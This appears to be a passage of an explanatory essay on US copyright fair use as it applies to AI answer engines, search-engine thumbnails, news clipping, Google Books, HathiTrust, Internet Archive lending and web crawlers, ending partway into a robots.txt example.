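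These two rulings disagree about who owns the market for a reference book, but they agree that listing an invented event does not turn it into a fact anyone may copy. The OED's entry for "Muggle", Rowling's word for a person without magic, is different because it records how English speakers use the word, including for people who merely lack some skill. A program that extracted every plot event from a novel into a database would be closer to the Lexicon, even if it kept none of the novel's sentences. Patterson's complaint about needless borrowing would also apply to a dictionary that shared Johnson's taste for decorative quotations and took too many from a living author's work.

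### Britannica and Merriam-Webster against AI companies

In September 2025, Merriam-Webster and its owner, Encyclopædia Britannica, sued Perplexity, which runs an AI "answer engine", in a federal court in New York. In a method called retrieval-augmented generation, Perplexity's system finds web pages relevant to a user's question, adds their text to the question, and has a language model write an answer from both. The publishers' *Britannica v. Perplexity Complaint* (2025) alleges that Perplexity infringes copyright when its crawler copies their pages, when its system feeds their articles to the model, and when its answers reproduce or closely paraphrase those articles. The complaint treats these acts as separate from the copying involved in training a model.

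In one of the publishers' examples, a user asked Perplexity how Merriam-Webster defines "plagiarize", and it returned the exact wording in the print edition of the *Collegiate Dictionary*. This alone does little harm, because the user asked for Merriam-Webster's definition and one definition is a tiny part of a dictionary. Lexicographers rely on the same reasoning when they print a novelist's sentence. A service that did this for any word would be much harder to excuse, because people use a dictionary to look up definitions.

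Another example resembles *Feist* because it turns on the selection and order of facts. A user asked for the top nine mysterious disappearances of people other than Amelia Earhart, and Perplexity listed the same nine people in the same order as a Britannica article, with nearly the same text. The disappearances are facts, but choosing and ordering nine of them can be original. But the question was almost the article's title, and in two further examples the user asked for "exact passages". Perplexity used this point when it asked the judge to dismiss the claim over answers in November 2025, as Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Asks Judge to Ax User Infringement Claim in AI Suit* (2025) reports. It called such questions "atypical usage" and argued that the user, not the company, does the copying. The publishers replied that Perplexity should not be able to shift liability to its users, according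 to MLex's *Britannica, Webster defend US copyright claims against Perplexity* (2025).

The publishers also bring trademark claims. They say Perplexity displays their names beside statements it invented, and beside articles from which it dropped paragraphs without telling readers. These claims would survive even if all the copying were fair use, because they concern what readers believe about the source of the text.

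A clause in Britannica's terms of use, quoted in the complaint, is more awkward for a dictionary publisher. It forbids using data mining tools on the site to train AI or to conduct "computer analysis" without written consent. A lexicographer who wanted to count how often Britannica uses "set in" would need permission. Britannica's position is not hypocritical, since the compilers of the British National Corpus did ask for permission, but Britannica is claiming control over facts that copyright leaves free. Breaching the terms would not by itself make such counting copyright infringement.

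The Perplexity case was still before Judge Rochon on 31 August 2026, according to *Map of Copyright Ltgn v. AI cs in United States* (2026), a chart from ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a website that tracks such lawsuits. The site's page on *Encyclopaedia Britannica v. Perplexity AI* gives 15 March 2027 as the deadline for exchanging evidence.

The two publishers sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in the same New York court on 13 March 2026. The suit concerns nearly 100,000 articles, according to The Next Web's *Encyclopedia Britannica and Merriam-Webster sue OpenAI* (2026). This complaint does challenge training, as well as retrieval, and it repeats the trademark theory, as the law firm Reed Smith's *Citation frustration part II* explains. ChatGPT Is Eating the World expected the suit to join the combined litigation against OpenAI and Microsoft and then pause. The parties in that litigation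 have asked Judge Sidney Stein to decide without a trial whether training is fair use. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that he accepted 56 briefs from outside groups in November 2026. In December 2025, Stein had allowed other publishers' claims over ChatGPT's output and the dilution of their trademarks to proceed, as Sookman describes in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI*. He was deciding only whether the claims were legally tenable, not whether OpenAI had infringed anything.

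On 4 December 2026 Britannica sued Anthropic in Delaware over training, retrieval and output. Entangled Text's *Encyclopaedia Britannica sues Anthropic* (2026), a report from a company that sells writing software, says the complaint cites near-verbatim answers from two Claude models and a web answer that copied a list about Alexander Hamilton and Aaron Burr. Britannica wants the court to order the destruction of any Claude models and training sets built with its articles. An order against only the copied answers could leave those models in use.

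## Search engines: copying pages and pictures to help people find them

Many publishers that object to AI companies' crawlers welcome search engines' crawlers, which copy the same pages but send readers to them. An American appeals court agreed with two companies that making other people's pictures searchable was fair use. Three other companies used much of the same technology to offer searchable news articles, broadcasts or photographs of homes, but lost in court.

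### How a search engine finds a page

Imagine a web of only three pages, each one sentence long:

- Page A: *The ferry leaves the harbour at noon.*
- Page B: *Fog closed the harbour.*
- Page C: *Fog delayed the noon ferry.*

A search engine's operator builds an inverted index in advance, because going through every page on the web for each request would take far too long. Like the index at the back of a book, it lists the pages on which each word appears, instead of the words on each page.

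| Word | Pages |
|---|---|
| at | A |
| closed | B |
| delayed | C |
| ferry | A, C |
| fog | B, C |
| harbour | A, B |
| leaves | A |
| noon | A, C |
| the | A, B, C |

When someone types "ferry fog", the engine looks up both words and finds that only page C appears in both rows. It doesn't have to go back to the pages.

The crawler has to copy entire pages because nobody knows which words people will search for. If it had saved only the first two words of each page, the index would not connect page C with "ferry", and this search would find nothing.

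Once the index exists, the operator could delete the pages and still answer the request. But a list of bare links would be hard to use, so search engines also show each page's title and a snippet, meaning a few words from the page around the search terms. The table cannot supply a snippet, since it doesn't record the order of the words, so the operator has to keep either the text or the position of every word. (Google also used to let people open its whole stored, or "cached", copy of a page, which a federal court in Nevada allowed in 2006.)

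The index is a clear case of non-expressive use, but the snippet is not, because the user reads words that an author chose. A snippet is normally a tiny part of a page, but a five-word snippet of page C would be the whole work, so nobody who read it would need to click the link.

### Two cases about thumbnails

This problem is greater with pictures, because a search engine can't quote a few words of a photograph to help users recognise it. Leslie Kelly, who photographed the American West, found 35 of his pictures in the database of Arriba Soft, a search engine that showed its results as small pictures instead of text. Arriba's crawler had downloaded each picture at full size, made a small, low-resolution "thumbnail" from it and deleted the full-size copy. Arriba removed the thumbnails taken from Kelly's own websites when he objected, and the others after he sued.

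Kelly argued that Arriba had not transformed his pictures, since it had reproduced them exactly and added nothing. In *Kelly v. Arriba Soft Corporation*, Judge Nelson (2003) rejected this argument for the Ninth Circuit because the copies had a different function, which he summarised as "improving access to information on the internet versus artistic expression". By contrast, converting a music CD into computer files changes the format, but people still use the files for entertainment. Nelson thought people were unlikely to use the thumbnails as art, because they blurred when enlarged. He also accepted that Arriba had to copy each picture whole, since users might not recognise a picture from only part of it.

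Kelly used his photographs to attract visitors to his website, where he sold advertising space, books and travel packages, and he could also have licensed them to other sites. Nelson found that the thumbnails would not harm either market, because they would lead people to Kelly's site and their resolution was too low for anyone to sell decent full-size pictures made from them. Two of the four factors favoured Arriba, one was neutral, and the creative nature of the photographs counted slightly for Kelly.

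Nelson assumed that people would have to visit Kelly's site to see a picture at full size. But in 1999 and 2000, clicking a thumbnail opened the full-size picture within Arriba's page or in a window on top of it, although the file came directly from the original website. The court ruled in 2002 that this display infringed Kelly's copyright, as the Congressional Research Service recounts in *"Fair Use" on the Internet*. It withdrew that opinion in 2003 because neither side had asked the trial judge to rule on the full-size pictures, so the precedent covers only the thumbnails.

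Four years later the same court heard a case brought by Perfect 10, which charged subscribers to see photographs of nude models and had licensed another company to sell reduced versions for mobile phones. Google did not index the password-protected part of Perfect 10's site. But other websites had posted the photographs without permission, and Google Image Search, which matched requests to the text associated with pictures, displayed thumbnails of them. A trial judge had ordered Google to stop, partly because people could save the thumbnails to their phones for free.

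In *Perfect 10, Inc. v. Amazon.com, Inc.*, Judge Ikuta (2007) agreed that the thumbnails would infringe Perfect 10's right to display its pictures unless Google had a defence, because Google stored them and sent them to users. (For the full-size pictures, Google only sent the user's browser the address of the website that stored them, which the court held was not a display by Google.) But she found the thumbnails "highly transformative", because a search engine turns a picture into "a pointer directing a user to a source of information". She suggested that a search engine may be more transformative than a parody, because a parody usually entertains people just as the original does.

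Google earned money from advertisements on some of the sites that had posted the photographs. Its programme for placing advertisements on other companies' sites brought in $630 million in total, or 46 per cent of its revenue, but the trial judge had no figure for the infringing sites. Ikuta held that the public benefit of image search outweighed Google's commercial use of the photographs. She treated the harm to sales of images for phones as hypothetical, because the trial judge had not found that anyone had saved a thumbnail to a phone. She concluded that the fourth factor favoured neither side.

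This treatment of market harm is the weakest part of the opinion. Ikuta had just held that Google had to show its defence would probably succeed, yet she did not count the missing evidence about downloads against Google. In *Campbell*, the Supreme Court had refused to rule for 2 Live Crew because of a similar gap in the evidence. Free thumbnails on every search engine could also plausibly have hurt a business that sold small pictures. The ruling was preliminary, and it lifted the order against the thumbnails because Google was likely to win on fair use.

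Non-expressive use alone cannot justify either decision, because a thumbnail shows people the photographer's subject, composition and lighting. Arriba's temporary full-size copies fit Sag's principle, since the crawler used them only to make thumbnails and then deleted them. Justifying the thumbnails required the further argument that they had a different purpose from the photographs and were too low in quality to replace them.

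### Three services that lost

Meltwater, a news monitoring company, built an index that linked words to articles, much like the table above. Its American subscribers, who paid thousands of dollars a year, could save search terms and receive matching articles by email every weekday. For each article, Meltwater sent the headline, up to 300 characters from the opening, and usually about 140 characters around the search term. Reporters try to put the most important part of a story in its opening, so the excerpts often included it.

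The Associated Press sued over 33 articles, and a single excerpt contained between 4.5 and 61 per cent of the article it came from. The shortest article was a 75-word report that modern pentathlon had restricted the use of needles. Subscribers received the first of its four sentences and nearly all of the second, so they had little left to learn by clicking through to the article.

Judge Denise Cote (2013), in *Associated Press v. Meltwater U.S. Holdings, Inc.*, was willing to assume that search engines make transformative use of the works they copy, but found that Meltwater did not work like one. Its subscribers clicked through to the articles in the case only 0.08 per cent of the time, and one employee had recommended telling customers that an excerpt "saves you time so you don't have to read the full article". Google's news alerts were on average half as long as Meltwater's excerpts, and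 Meltwater sent its Canadian customers only headlines, so it could hardly claim to need the longer excerpts. The Associated Press also licensed excerpts to three of Meltwater's competitors, so Meltwater was avoiding a fee in an established market.

In *Sorry Fair Use, Court Says News Clipping Service Infringes On AP Copyrights* (2013), the technology blog Techdirt objected to the use of the click rate, arguing that people might not click because Meltwater's matches were irrelevant or the articles weren't very good. That criticism is fair, and the rate is hard to interpret without a comparable one for an ordinary search engine. But Meltwater had to prove its defence, and it had refused to give the Associated Press more data about clicks. Even without the click rate, the length of the excerpts and Meltwater's own marketing would have supported Cote's conclusion.

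TVEyes, the broadcast-recording service, had a better claim to be helping people find something, because broadcasters don't usually offer a way to search everything said on air in the past month. For about $500 a month, a client could enter a word, see every broadcast that mentioned it, and play as many ten-minute clips as they wanted, each starting fourteen seconds before the word was spoken.

In *Fox News Network, LLC v. TVEyes, Inc.* (2018), the Second Circuit considered searching and watching separately and expressed no view on searching, which was no longer in dispute. Judge Dennis Jacobs accepted that watching the clips was "somewhat transformative" because it spared clients from monitoring weeks of television, but the clients still wanted the news, as Fox's ordinary viewers did. Since most news segments are short, a ten-minute clip probably gave them everything Fox had to say on a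 subject. Jacobs therefore found that the first factor favoured TVEyes only slightly and that the amount shown and the market harm outweighed it.

He treated TVEyes's success as evidence of market harm. He reasoned that if clients would pay so much to search for and watch clips, TVEyes or a similar company should have been willing to pay Fox for the right to supply them. This reasoning risks the circularity that Leval warned about, and it attributes to Fox's programmes some of the value that TVEyes added by making them searchable. It is sounder if the clips replaced something Fox was entitled to sell, and the finding about their length supports the view that they did.

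Judge Lewis Kaplan agreed with the result but doubted that letting users watch clips was transformative at all. He compared the search function to finding fish in the sea, and supplying the clips to catching the fish and laying them out, unchanged, on a fishmonger's ice. The Supreme Court declined to hear TVEyes's appeal. The law firm Proskauer thought the ruling gave market effect more weight than transformative use, which seemed to depart from recent decisions.

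In the last of the three cases, *VHT, Inc. v. Zillow Group, Inc.* (2019), the Ninth Circuit applied its own thumbnail decisions. VHT, a company that photographs homes for estate agents, sued the property website Zillow over Digs, the site's home design section. Zillow had selected and tagged 3,921 of VHT's photographs so that visitors could search for rooms by their features. The court accepted that Digs was a type of search engine but held that this did not make the use fair. Digs searched a closed collection instead of the web, and it displayed the full pictures to show attractive rooms, which was much the same reason VHT had taken them. VHT had licensed only a handful of photographs for other uses, but the court regarded that market as more than hypothetical.

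### Finding a work and replacing it

Neither the amount copied nor the pursuit of profit separated the winners from the losers. Arriba and Google won although they copied and displayed whole pictures, while Meltwater lost although its subscribers usually received only part of an article. All five companies were businesses. TVEyes lost its case even though the first factor favored it.

The outcomes depended mainly on whether people still needed the original after using the service. Someone who saw one of Kelly's thumbnails could recognise the photograph but couldn't make a good print of it. Meltwater's subscribers often got the essence of the news from its excerpts, TVEyes's clients got the whole segment, and visitors to Digs got the full image of the room. Cote also stressed that Meltwater's service was closed to the public, but this seems less important, because a free email with the same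 excerpts would have replaced the articles just as well, and for more readers.

Existing licences strengthened the case against Meltwater, but they don't explain all five results, because Perfect 10 also had a licensee selling small pictures. The two cases differed in their evidence. If Perfect 10 had shown that thousands of people were saving Google's thumbnails to their phones instead of paying, its case would have been much more like the one against Meltwater.

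### Whether the thumbnail cases apply to AI training

AI companies now cite *Kelly* and *Perfect 10* to defend copying works to train generative models. In August 2026, the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and two other technology trade groups supported them in a lawsuit over the language models of Mosaic, an AI developer. CCIA's *Brief of the Computer and Communications Industry Association* (2026) calls training the "natural technological evolution" of image search and of searching scanned books. In each case, the groups argue, a company copies whole works to build a new tool, not to supply the works themselves. A developer that wanted to give people the novels themselves could do so far more cheaply with an ordinary database. Training instead produces statistical parameters that no author owns and no human can read.

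The trade groups describe image search as a non-expressive use, which is wrong about the thumbnails, because millions of people look at them. The mistake doesn't necessarily hurt their argument. If a court can excuse copies that people see, it should find it easier, other things being equal, to excuse training copies that nobody sees. But the court excused the thumbnails because of how people used them, so the comparison also gives a court reason to ask how people use the finished model.

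The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital rights group, filed a brief in the same case with Chamber of Progress, a technology industry coalition. It uses the thumbnail decisions more narrowly, to answer the argument by the authors suing Mosaic that copyright exists to encourage human creativity, which a machine's output does not require. The Foundation replies that search engines and plagiarism checkers served the purposes of copyright even though courts did not require them to lead to new copyrightable works. This is a good answer to the claim that fair use must produce more human authorship, but it doesn't address the authors' other complaint, that the output may compete with their books. The Foundation answers that separately, arguing that copyright does not protect authors from competition by works that copy none of their expression.

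The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, took the opposite side in an October 2026 brief against OpenAI and Microsoft in the combined New York litigation. It objects to the defendants' claim that "fair use applies for all the same reasons" as in earlier cases. It argues that precedents may be instructive, but fair use depends on the facts of each case, and the image-search cases are distinguishable. It also contends that training has no transformative purpose, that there is now a robust market for training licences, and that *Warhol* has significantly undermined the earlier decisions.

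The point about *Warhol* is weak as applied to thumbnails, because a thumbnail serves a different purpose from the original photograph, while the two portraits of Prince served the same one. The two Ninth Circuit opinions offer a stronger reason to distinguish AI training. Both judges approved of image search because it directed people to a source, and Nelson relied on the prospect that they would visit Kelly's website. A generative model can produce text or pictures without directing anyone to the works it was trained on, and some AI services answer questions in place of the sources they use.

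The cases therefore help AI developers defend their copying more than what their models produce. They show that a company may copy entire creative works for profit if its purpose is sufficiently different, even if the copies are exact. But Nelson also relied on Arriba's thumbnails being useless as photographs. An image model trained on Kelly's pictures could produce a large, sharp view of a desert canyon for a website that might otherwise have licensed one of his. If the new picture contained none of his expression, it would not be a copy, but it could replace his photograph in a way that a thumbnail could not, and nobody would need to visit his site to see it.

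## Scanned libraries: searching and counting the words in millions of books

Before 2004, nobody could search the text of most library books by computer. That year Google began scanning the collections of major research libraries without asking the copyright owners. Authors sued Google in 2005 and a group of its partner libraries in 2011, and lost almost completely both times. The Internet Archive, a nonprofit digital library, also scanned whole books but lent the scans to readers, and it lost to four publishers in 2024. The Second Circuit decided all three appeals, so disagreement between courts about fair use does not explain the different results.

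### Who kept the copies and what a search returned

Google's partners included the University of Michigan, Harvard, Stanford and Oxford. The libraries chose which books to send. Google scanned every page, converted the images into text with software, and built an index. It kept the images so that it could extract the text again when the software improved. By the time the Second Circuit decided *Authors Guild v. Google, Inc.* (2015), Google had scanned more than 20 million books, most of them non-fiction and out of print.

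Each library could download digital copies of the books it had supplied. In 2008, thirteen universities announced plans to pool theirs and founded HathiTrust to do it. When the Second Circuit decided *Authors Guild, Inc. v. HathiTrust* in 2014, HathiTrust had 80 member institutions and more than ten million works. It kept one copy of each work on a server in Michigan, another on a server in Indiana that shared the traffic, and two on encrypted backup tapes in separate places on the Michigan campus. Google also had its own copy, so one printed book could have five complete digital copies.

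Anyone could search HathiTrust's collection. A search for "harbour" listed the books that contained the word, the pages it appeared on and how many times it appeared on each. Users saw none of the text unless the copyright owner had allowed it. Google Books also counted the occurrences in each book, but it showed up to three snippets of the text as well. A snippet was normally an eighth of a page, or three lines of a 24-line page.

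Google designed the snippets so that nobody could piece a book together from them. It divided each page into fixed strips and showed no more than one strip from a page for any search term. A search for the same term brought up the same three strips every time, even from another computer. A user could see more by trying other words, but Google permanently blocked one strip on every page and one whole page in ten, a little over a fifth of the book. It showed no snippets from dictionaries, cookbooks or books of short poems, because a few lines of these may be all a reader wants. It also let rights holders remove a book from snippet view through an online form.

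The authors' lawyers tested these limits by having researchers search the plaintiffs' books for several weeks. The researchers recovered less than 16 per cent of any book, mostly in scattered fragments.

### The HathiTrust ruling

Judge Barrington Parker, who wrote the 2014 opinion, readily found that the first factor favored fair use. He called a searchable database of full texts "a quintessentially transformative use", because a list of page numbers hardly resembles the pages and there was no evidence that the authors wrote their books so that people could search them. He also corrected the trial judge, Harold Baer, who had relied partly on HathiTrust's "invaluable" contribution to knowledge. Parker wrote that usefulness does not make a use transformative, and that the copy has to serve a different function from the original without replacing it.

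The collection included every kind of book, but Parker thought the second factor, the nature of the works, mattered little when the purpose was transformative. On the third factor, he held that HathiTrust had to copy entire books to make them searchable, and that four copies were reasonable because the second server and the tapes protected the collection against disaster. The fourth factor also favoured HathiTrust, since nobody would accept a list of page numbers as a substitute for a book. The authors admitted they could not identify any specific, quantifiable harm they had suffered.

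Parker came close to Sag's idea of "non-expressive use", though he did not use the term, when he stressed that the search put no "new, human-readable copies" of any book into circulation. The case is probably the closest precedent to Sag's definition, because even Turnitin could send a teacher a student's essay. In *Google Books Round 86*, a 2014 post on his blog, the Laboratorium, Grimmelmann described the opinion as the work of a court that did not think the case was hard.

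HathiTrust also gave whole books to readers with a certified disability that kept them from using print, such as blindness or an inability to turn pages. Software could read the text aloud or magnify it. Only the University of Michigan offered this at the time. Baer had called this use transformative too, but Parker disagreed, because these readers wanted the books for the same reason as everyone else. A translation likewise gives a book to people who could not otherwise read it, yet it still needs the author's permission.

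The court nevertheless held that this use was fair. When Congress wrote fair use into the Copyright Act, a House committee cited making copies for blind people as an example. Publishers also sold so few books in accessible formats that authors commonly gave up their royalties on them. This part of the ruling cannot rest on non-expressive use, because the readers received the full text.

The court left two other questions undecided. HathiTrust planned to let libraries print replacements for lost or damaged books when they could not buy copies at a fair price, but the plaintiffs had not shown that any of their own books were at risk of being replaced this way. The University of Michigan had planned to give its library users digital access to books whose copyright owners it could not find, but suspended the project when it became concerned that its checks were not screening out books still in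 print.

### The Google ruling

Google was harder to defend because it was a business and showed people some of the text. Pierre Leval, whose article had introduced the term "transformative use", began the 2015 opinion by saying that the dispute "tests the boundaries of fair use", but he had "no difficulty" in finding the search function highly transformative. The Association of Research Libraries thought this answered critics who said that courts had strayed from Leval's original idea by excusing exact copies of whole works. His article had already allowed for such copying, since a different purpose was enough to meet its test.

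The snippets needed their own justification. Leval imagined someone looking for books about Einstein's theories who finds one that mentions "Einstein" 39 times, but a snippet might show that Einstein is the author's cat. A few lines of context help a searcher decide whether to get the book.

The plaintiffs' books were all factual, including Jim Bouton's baseball memoir *Ball Four*, but Leval did not count this in Google's favor under the second factor. Writers of factual books own their wording as much as novelists do, and he said he would have reached the same conclusion about fiction.

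Under the third factor, Leval held that copying the whole book was "literally necessary" for the search. For the snippets, he gave more weight to how much the public could see than to how much Google had copied. Even the 16 per cent that the researchers recovered overstated the problem, since readers want sentences in order, but he added that a continuous passage of that length would raise "a very different question". He observed that a program could reveal every word of a book in alphabetical order and the result would be of little use as a substitute. The same is clearly true of the word-count table made from the two sentences about the harbour.

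On the fourth factor, Leval accepted that snippets would cost authors some sales. A student who needed the year Franklin Roosevelt caught polio could find it, 1921, in a snippet from a biography and never look at the book again. But the student wanted a fact, which the biographer did not own, and did not need the three lines of prose around it. Leval required a significant effect on the market, not just a few lost sales, and he thought snippets would rarely satisfy someone who wanted the author's expression.

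His opening remark about boundaries fits the snippets better than the search. He approved the snippets only as Google then designed them, and a version that showed whole pages might well have failed. A trial judge later treated the two library rulings as marking the outer limit of fair use. HathiTrust (2023) objected in a brief that every fair use dispute tests the boundaries and that both services were well inside them. The second claim is fair for HathiTrust's own search but overstated for Google's snippets.

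### Profit, licence fees and security

The authors suing Google stressed that it was making money. Google did not advertise on the book search pages or take payment when users followed its links to buy a book, but the authors argued that the project strengthened its dominance of internet search. Leval accepted that Google had a profit motive, as newspapers, publishers of criticism and parodists usually do, but held that this did not outweigh a convincing transformative purpose when the copying did not significantly substitute for the original books.

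The authors also claimed they were losing licence fees. Against HathiTrust, they argued that a market for licensing books for search might develop, so every unlicensed copy was a lost opportunity. Parker replied that lost fees count only if the use replaces the original, and a search index does not. Against Google, the authors could point to actual deals. Publishers let Amazon show parts of their books, and the settlement rejected in 2011 would have required Google to pay for its use of the scans. Leval answered that these arrangements let people read substantial portions of the books, whereas Google Books mainly supplied information about them, and authors have no exclusive right to sell that information.

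He contrasted snippets with telephone ringtones. A ringtone is also a short extract, but people buy it to hear the best-loved part of the song, whereas the searcher's word determines where a snippet falls. Nobody would need a licence to tell a customer what key the song is in. This is a better answer than saying that no market exists, because it would still hold if publishers began selling search licences. But it applies only while the service provides information about the books rather than a substitute for reading them.

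The security objection was stronger. If hackers stole the scans and posted them online, people could read the books for free, even if the search function itself was harmless. Leval agreed that a copier who exposed authors to an unreasonable risk of this might lose its fair use defence, so the court had to consider evidence of how great the risk was.

HathiTrust had many security measures to protect its scans. It kept its servers in locked racks to which only nine people had keys, in rooms with video surveillance that staff entered with a card and a biometric scan. Firewalls protected the network, and the people who ran the backup system did not have the key to decrypt the tapes. If someone read the collection's freely available books at machine speed, a system called "choke" temporarily blocked them. The plaintiffs offered almost nothing to rebut this evidence. Google kept its scans on computers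 closed to the public internet and protected them as it did its own confidential information, and the plaintiffs' own security expert praised its systems. The plaintiffs quoted a warning in Google's 2012 financial filing that breaches could happen, but a routine disclosure of risk did not show that Google had been careless.

The plaintiffs also feared that the libraries would misuse or lose the copies Google had given them. Leval considered this danger speculative because the libraries had promised in their contracts to obey copyright law and guard the files. He reasoned that a library could hire Google to scan its books for searching, since it could lawfully have scanned them itself. In its petition to the Supreme Court, the Authors Guild (2015) instead described the arrangement as a trade in which Google gave the libraries digital copies in return for access to their books. The Guild argued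 that copying without new expression should not count as transformative, and that the appeals courts disagreed with each other on this question. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2016.

### Counting words across two centuries

The scans also let researchers study far more books than they could read. In *Quantitative Analysis of Culture Using Millions of Digitized Books* (2011), a *Science* article that Leval cited, Jean-Baptiste Michel and colleagues analysed some 500 billion words in about five million of Google's books. They estimated that these made up 4 per cent of all books ever printed. By counting words, they found a pattern that no single book could have shown. Mentions of the Jewish painter Marc Chagall, whose work the Nazis suppressed, became more frequent in English, but his full name appeared only once in the German books from 1936 to 1944.

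The public can run similar searches with Google's Ngram Viewer. An n-gram is a run of *n* words, so "harbour" is a 1-gram and "the harbour master" is a 3-gram. For each year, the program divides the number of times an n-gram occurs by the size of that year's collection. These invented figures show why the division matters:

| Year | Occurrences of "harbour" | Total words | Occurrences per million words |
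|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 60,000 | 1,500,000,000 | 40 |
| 2000 | 240,000 | 12,000,000,000 | 20 |

For 1900 the calculation is 60,000 ÷ 1,500,000,000 × 1,000,000 = 40 occurrences per million words. The word occurs four times as many times in the books from 2000, but those books contain eight times as many words in total, so its frequency has halved.

The Viewer covers runs of up to five words, and overlapping runs of only three were enough to rebuild the sentences about the fog. To prevent such reconstruction, Google pools the books and leaves out any n-gram that occurs fewer than 40 times in the whole collection, a threshold that an original simile would almost never reach.

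The frequencies are harder to interpret than to calculate. Pechenick, Danforth and Dodds (2015), in *Characterizing the Google Books Corpus*, point out that the collection is like a library with one copy of each book, so an unread novel counts as much as a bestseller. Suppose one writer published ten sea stories in 1900 and used "harbour" 600 times in each. Those 6,000 occurrences would raise the word's frequency in the table from 40 to about 44 per million, even if nobody bought the books. A growing share of scientific books could also make "harbour" appear to decline while novelists used it as much as ever. *Guideline for improving the reliability of Google Ngram studies* (2019) adds that printed books may not represent a culture as a whole.

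Researchers have kept using the data despite these problems. *Who you are or what you have*, a study of whether writers put the person or the disability first, uses the 2019 English collection of more than eight million books and nearly two trillion words. *Performative planning creates a values mismatch between wildfire plans and community needs* compares the vocabulary of wildfire plans with that of books in general. It acknowledges that the collection contains too many academic texts and that the text recognition varies in quality, but considers the data relatively reliable if researchers take precautions.

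Scholars who do this kind of work filed a friend-of-the-court brief in the HathiTrust case, and Sag was one of their lawyers. They argued that copyright should not stop researchers from using computers to extract facts about books. Their best-known example was a count of how often writers used "the United States is" and "the United States are", which showed that most writers came to treat the country as singular only in the later nineteenth century.

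In 2012 Baer cited the example and used the scholars' word "non-expressive" to describe such research. Denny Chin, the trial judge in the Google case, repeated the example in 2013 from the scholars' brief in that case, and Leval quoted Chin's account on appeal. The brief gave the judges a concrete benefit to weigh against the authors' objections, but it does not seem to have decided either case. Parker's opinion lists the scholars among those who filed briefs but relies on the search function, and Leval treated word counting as an additional transformative purpose.

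### When the Internet Archive lent the whole book

The Internet Archive scanned printed books that a partner organisation had bought or been given and then stored in shipping containers. Anyone with a free account could borrow up to ten scans at a time for up to fourteen days. The Archive normally lent no more copies of a book at once than it had on paper, a practice called controlled digital lending. From 2018 it also counted copies that other libraries owned but did not circulate towards this limit. During the first months of the pandemic in 2020, it let as many as 10,000 people borrow the same book at once. Four large publishers sued over 127 titles, including *The Catcher in the Rye* and *Wind Power for Dummies*.

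By the time of the appeal, the Archive hosted 3.2 million scans of copyrighted books, and readers borrowed about 70,000 a day. In the Second Circuit's *Hachette Book Group, Inc. v. Internet Archive* (2024), Judge Beth Robinson held that all four fair-use factors favoured the publishers. The scans served "the same exact purpose" as the printed books, to let people read them, and lending one scan for each printed copy did not change that. The Archive also argued that it made lending more efficient. Robinson distinguished it from TVEyes because the publishers' e-books already offered the same convenience.

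On the second factor, she held that even the non-fiction titles contained original expression. On the third, she contrasted the Archive with Google and HathiTrust, which had also copied entire books but had not revealed the copies to the public.

The parties disputed the evidence on the fourth factor. The Archive's experts found that sales and library loans of the publishers' books did not rise when it ended its emergency lending. Robinson gave this little weight because the lending ended as the first wave of the pandemic was easing, when demand for e-books was falling anyway. The publishers offered no figures of their own, but the Archive had the burden of proof, and Robinson thought it obvious that free copies would replace paid ones if the practice became widespread. The Archive had also promoted its service to libraries with the line "You Don't Have to Buy it Again!", which made that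 inference easier.

Robinson sided with the Archive on one point, agreeing that its lending was not commercial. The trial judge had called it commercial, partly because the Archive's website asked for donations. HathiTrust had warned that most American libraries would be commercial by that standard.

Setting the services side by side shows how little the scanning itself mattered:

| Service | What users received | Commercial motive | Transformative | Fair use |
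|---|---|---|---|---|
| HathiTrust search | Page numbers and word counts | No | Yes | Yes |
| Google Books | Word counts and a few snippets | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| HathiTrust for print-disabled readers | The whole book | No | No | Yes |
| Internet Archive | The whole book, on loan | No | No | No |

All four copied entire books without permission, so copying alone does not explain the different results. Profit does not explain them either, since Google had a commercial motive and won, while the Archive, a charity, lent books for free and lost. The two differed in what they let readers see. Leval nearly predicted the Archive's loss in 2015, when he wrote that the authors would have had a strong claim if Google had made the digitised books accessible to the public.

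The third row complicates the comparison because HathiTrust won even though it delivered whole books to print-disabled readers. Those readers had almost nothing to buy, whereas all 127 of the publishers' titles were on sale as e-books. The Archive therefore seems to have lost because the text it delivered replaced something the publishers were selling.

It remains somewhat uncertain whether libraries may lend scans of books that nobody sells in electronic form. The order against the Archive covered only books with a licensed electronic edition, and most of the books that Google scanned were out of print. During the pandemic, HathiTrust let members of closed libraries read scans of books that their library held on paper. It asked the court not to condemn such services along with the Archive's, and Robinson did not rule on them. A library that lent scans of out-of-print books could argue that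 it was taking no sales from anyone, but it would still have to explain how reading a scan serves a different purpose from reading the book.

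## Web archives, crawlers and the site owner's refusal

The Internet Archive shows readers whole web pages as well as whole books. Anyone can type an address into its Wayback Machine, choose a date and read the page as it looked then, even if the owner has since rewritten or deleted it. The publishers who successfully sued the Archive over book lending did not challenge this service, and no American court appears to have decided whether it is lawful.

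### What two web archives keep

The Internet Archive has been saving web pages since 1996. Its crawler, Heritrix, makes a dated copy of each page it visits, so the collection can hold many versions of the same page. Fines Schlumberger (2026) reports in *L’enclosure des communs numériques sous la pression de l’IA* that the collection reached one trillion pages on 22 October 2025, and that the Archive and its partners save more than a billion addresses a day. Journalists, historians and lawyers use it to find pages that have disappeared. The Pew Research Center found that 38 per cent of web pages from 2013 were gone ten years later.

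Common Crawl, a smaller American nonprofit, serves people who want to process pages rather than read them. Since 2008 it has published large samples of the web, usually of billions of pages each, in files that anyone can download for free. One set of files contains the pages as the websites sent them, and another contains only their text. Researchers use the files to study language and the structure of the web, and AI developers use them to train models. In 2020, a filtered version of Common Crawl supplied about 60 per cent of the text that OpenAI's GPT-3 model processed in training.

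Sag's argument about non-expressive use plainly fails for the Wayback Machine, which exists to show people complete pages and so needs a different defence. Its director, Mark Graham, wrote in Techdirt's *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is* (2026) that it "is built for human readers". He meant to reassure publishers who feared that AI companies were using it to collect their articles. Common Crawl is harder to classify. It doesn't show pages to anyone when it crawls and stores them, but it gives complete copies to outside users, and whether the use is expressive then depends on whether they, for example, count the words for linguistic research or read the articles.

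### A request in three lines

Website owners usually tell crawlers what they may fetch in a robots.txt file, which can be as short as this:

```
User-agent: archive.org_bot
Disallow: /
Allow: /press/
```

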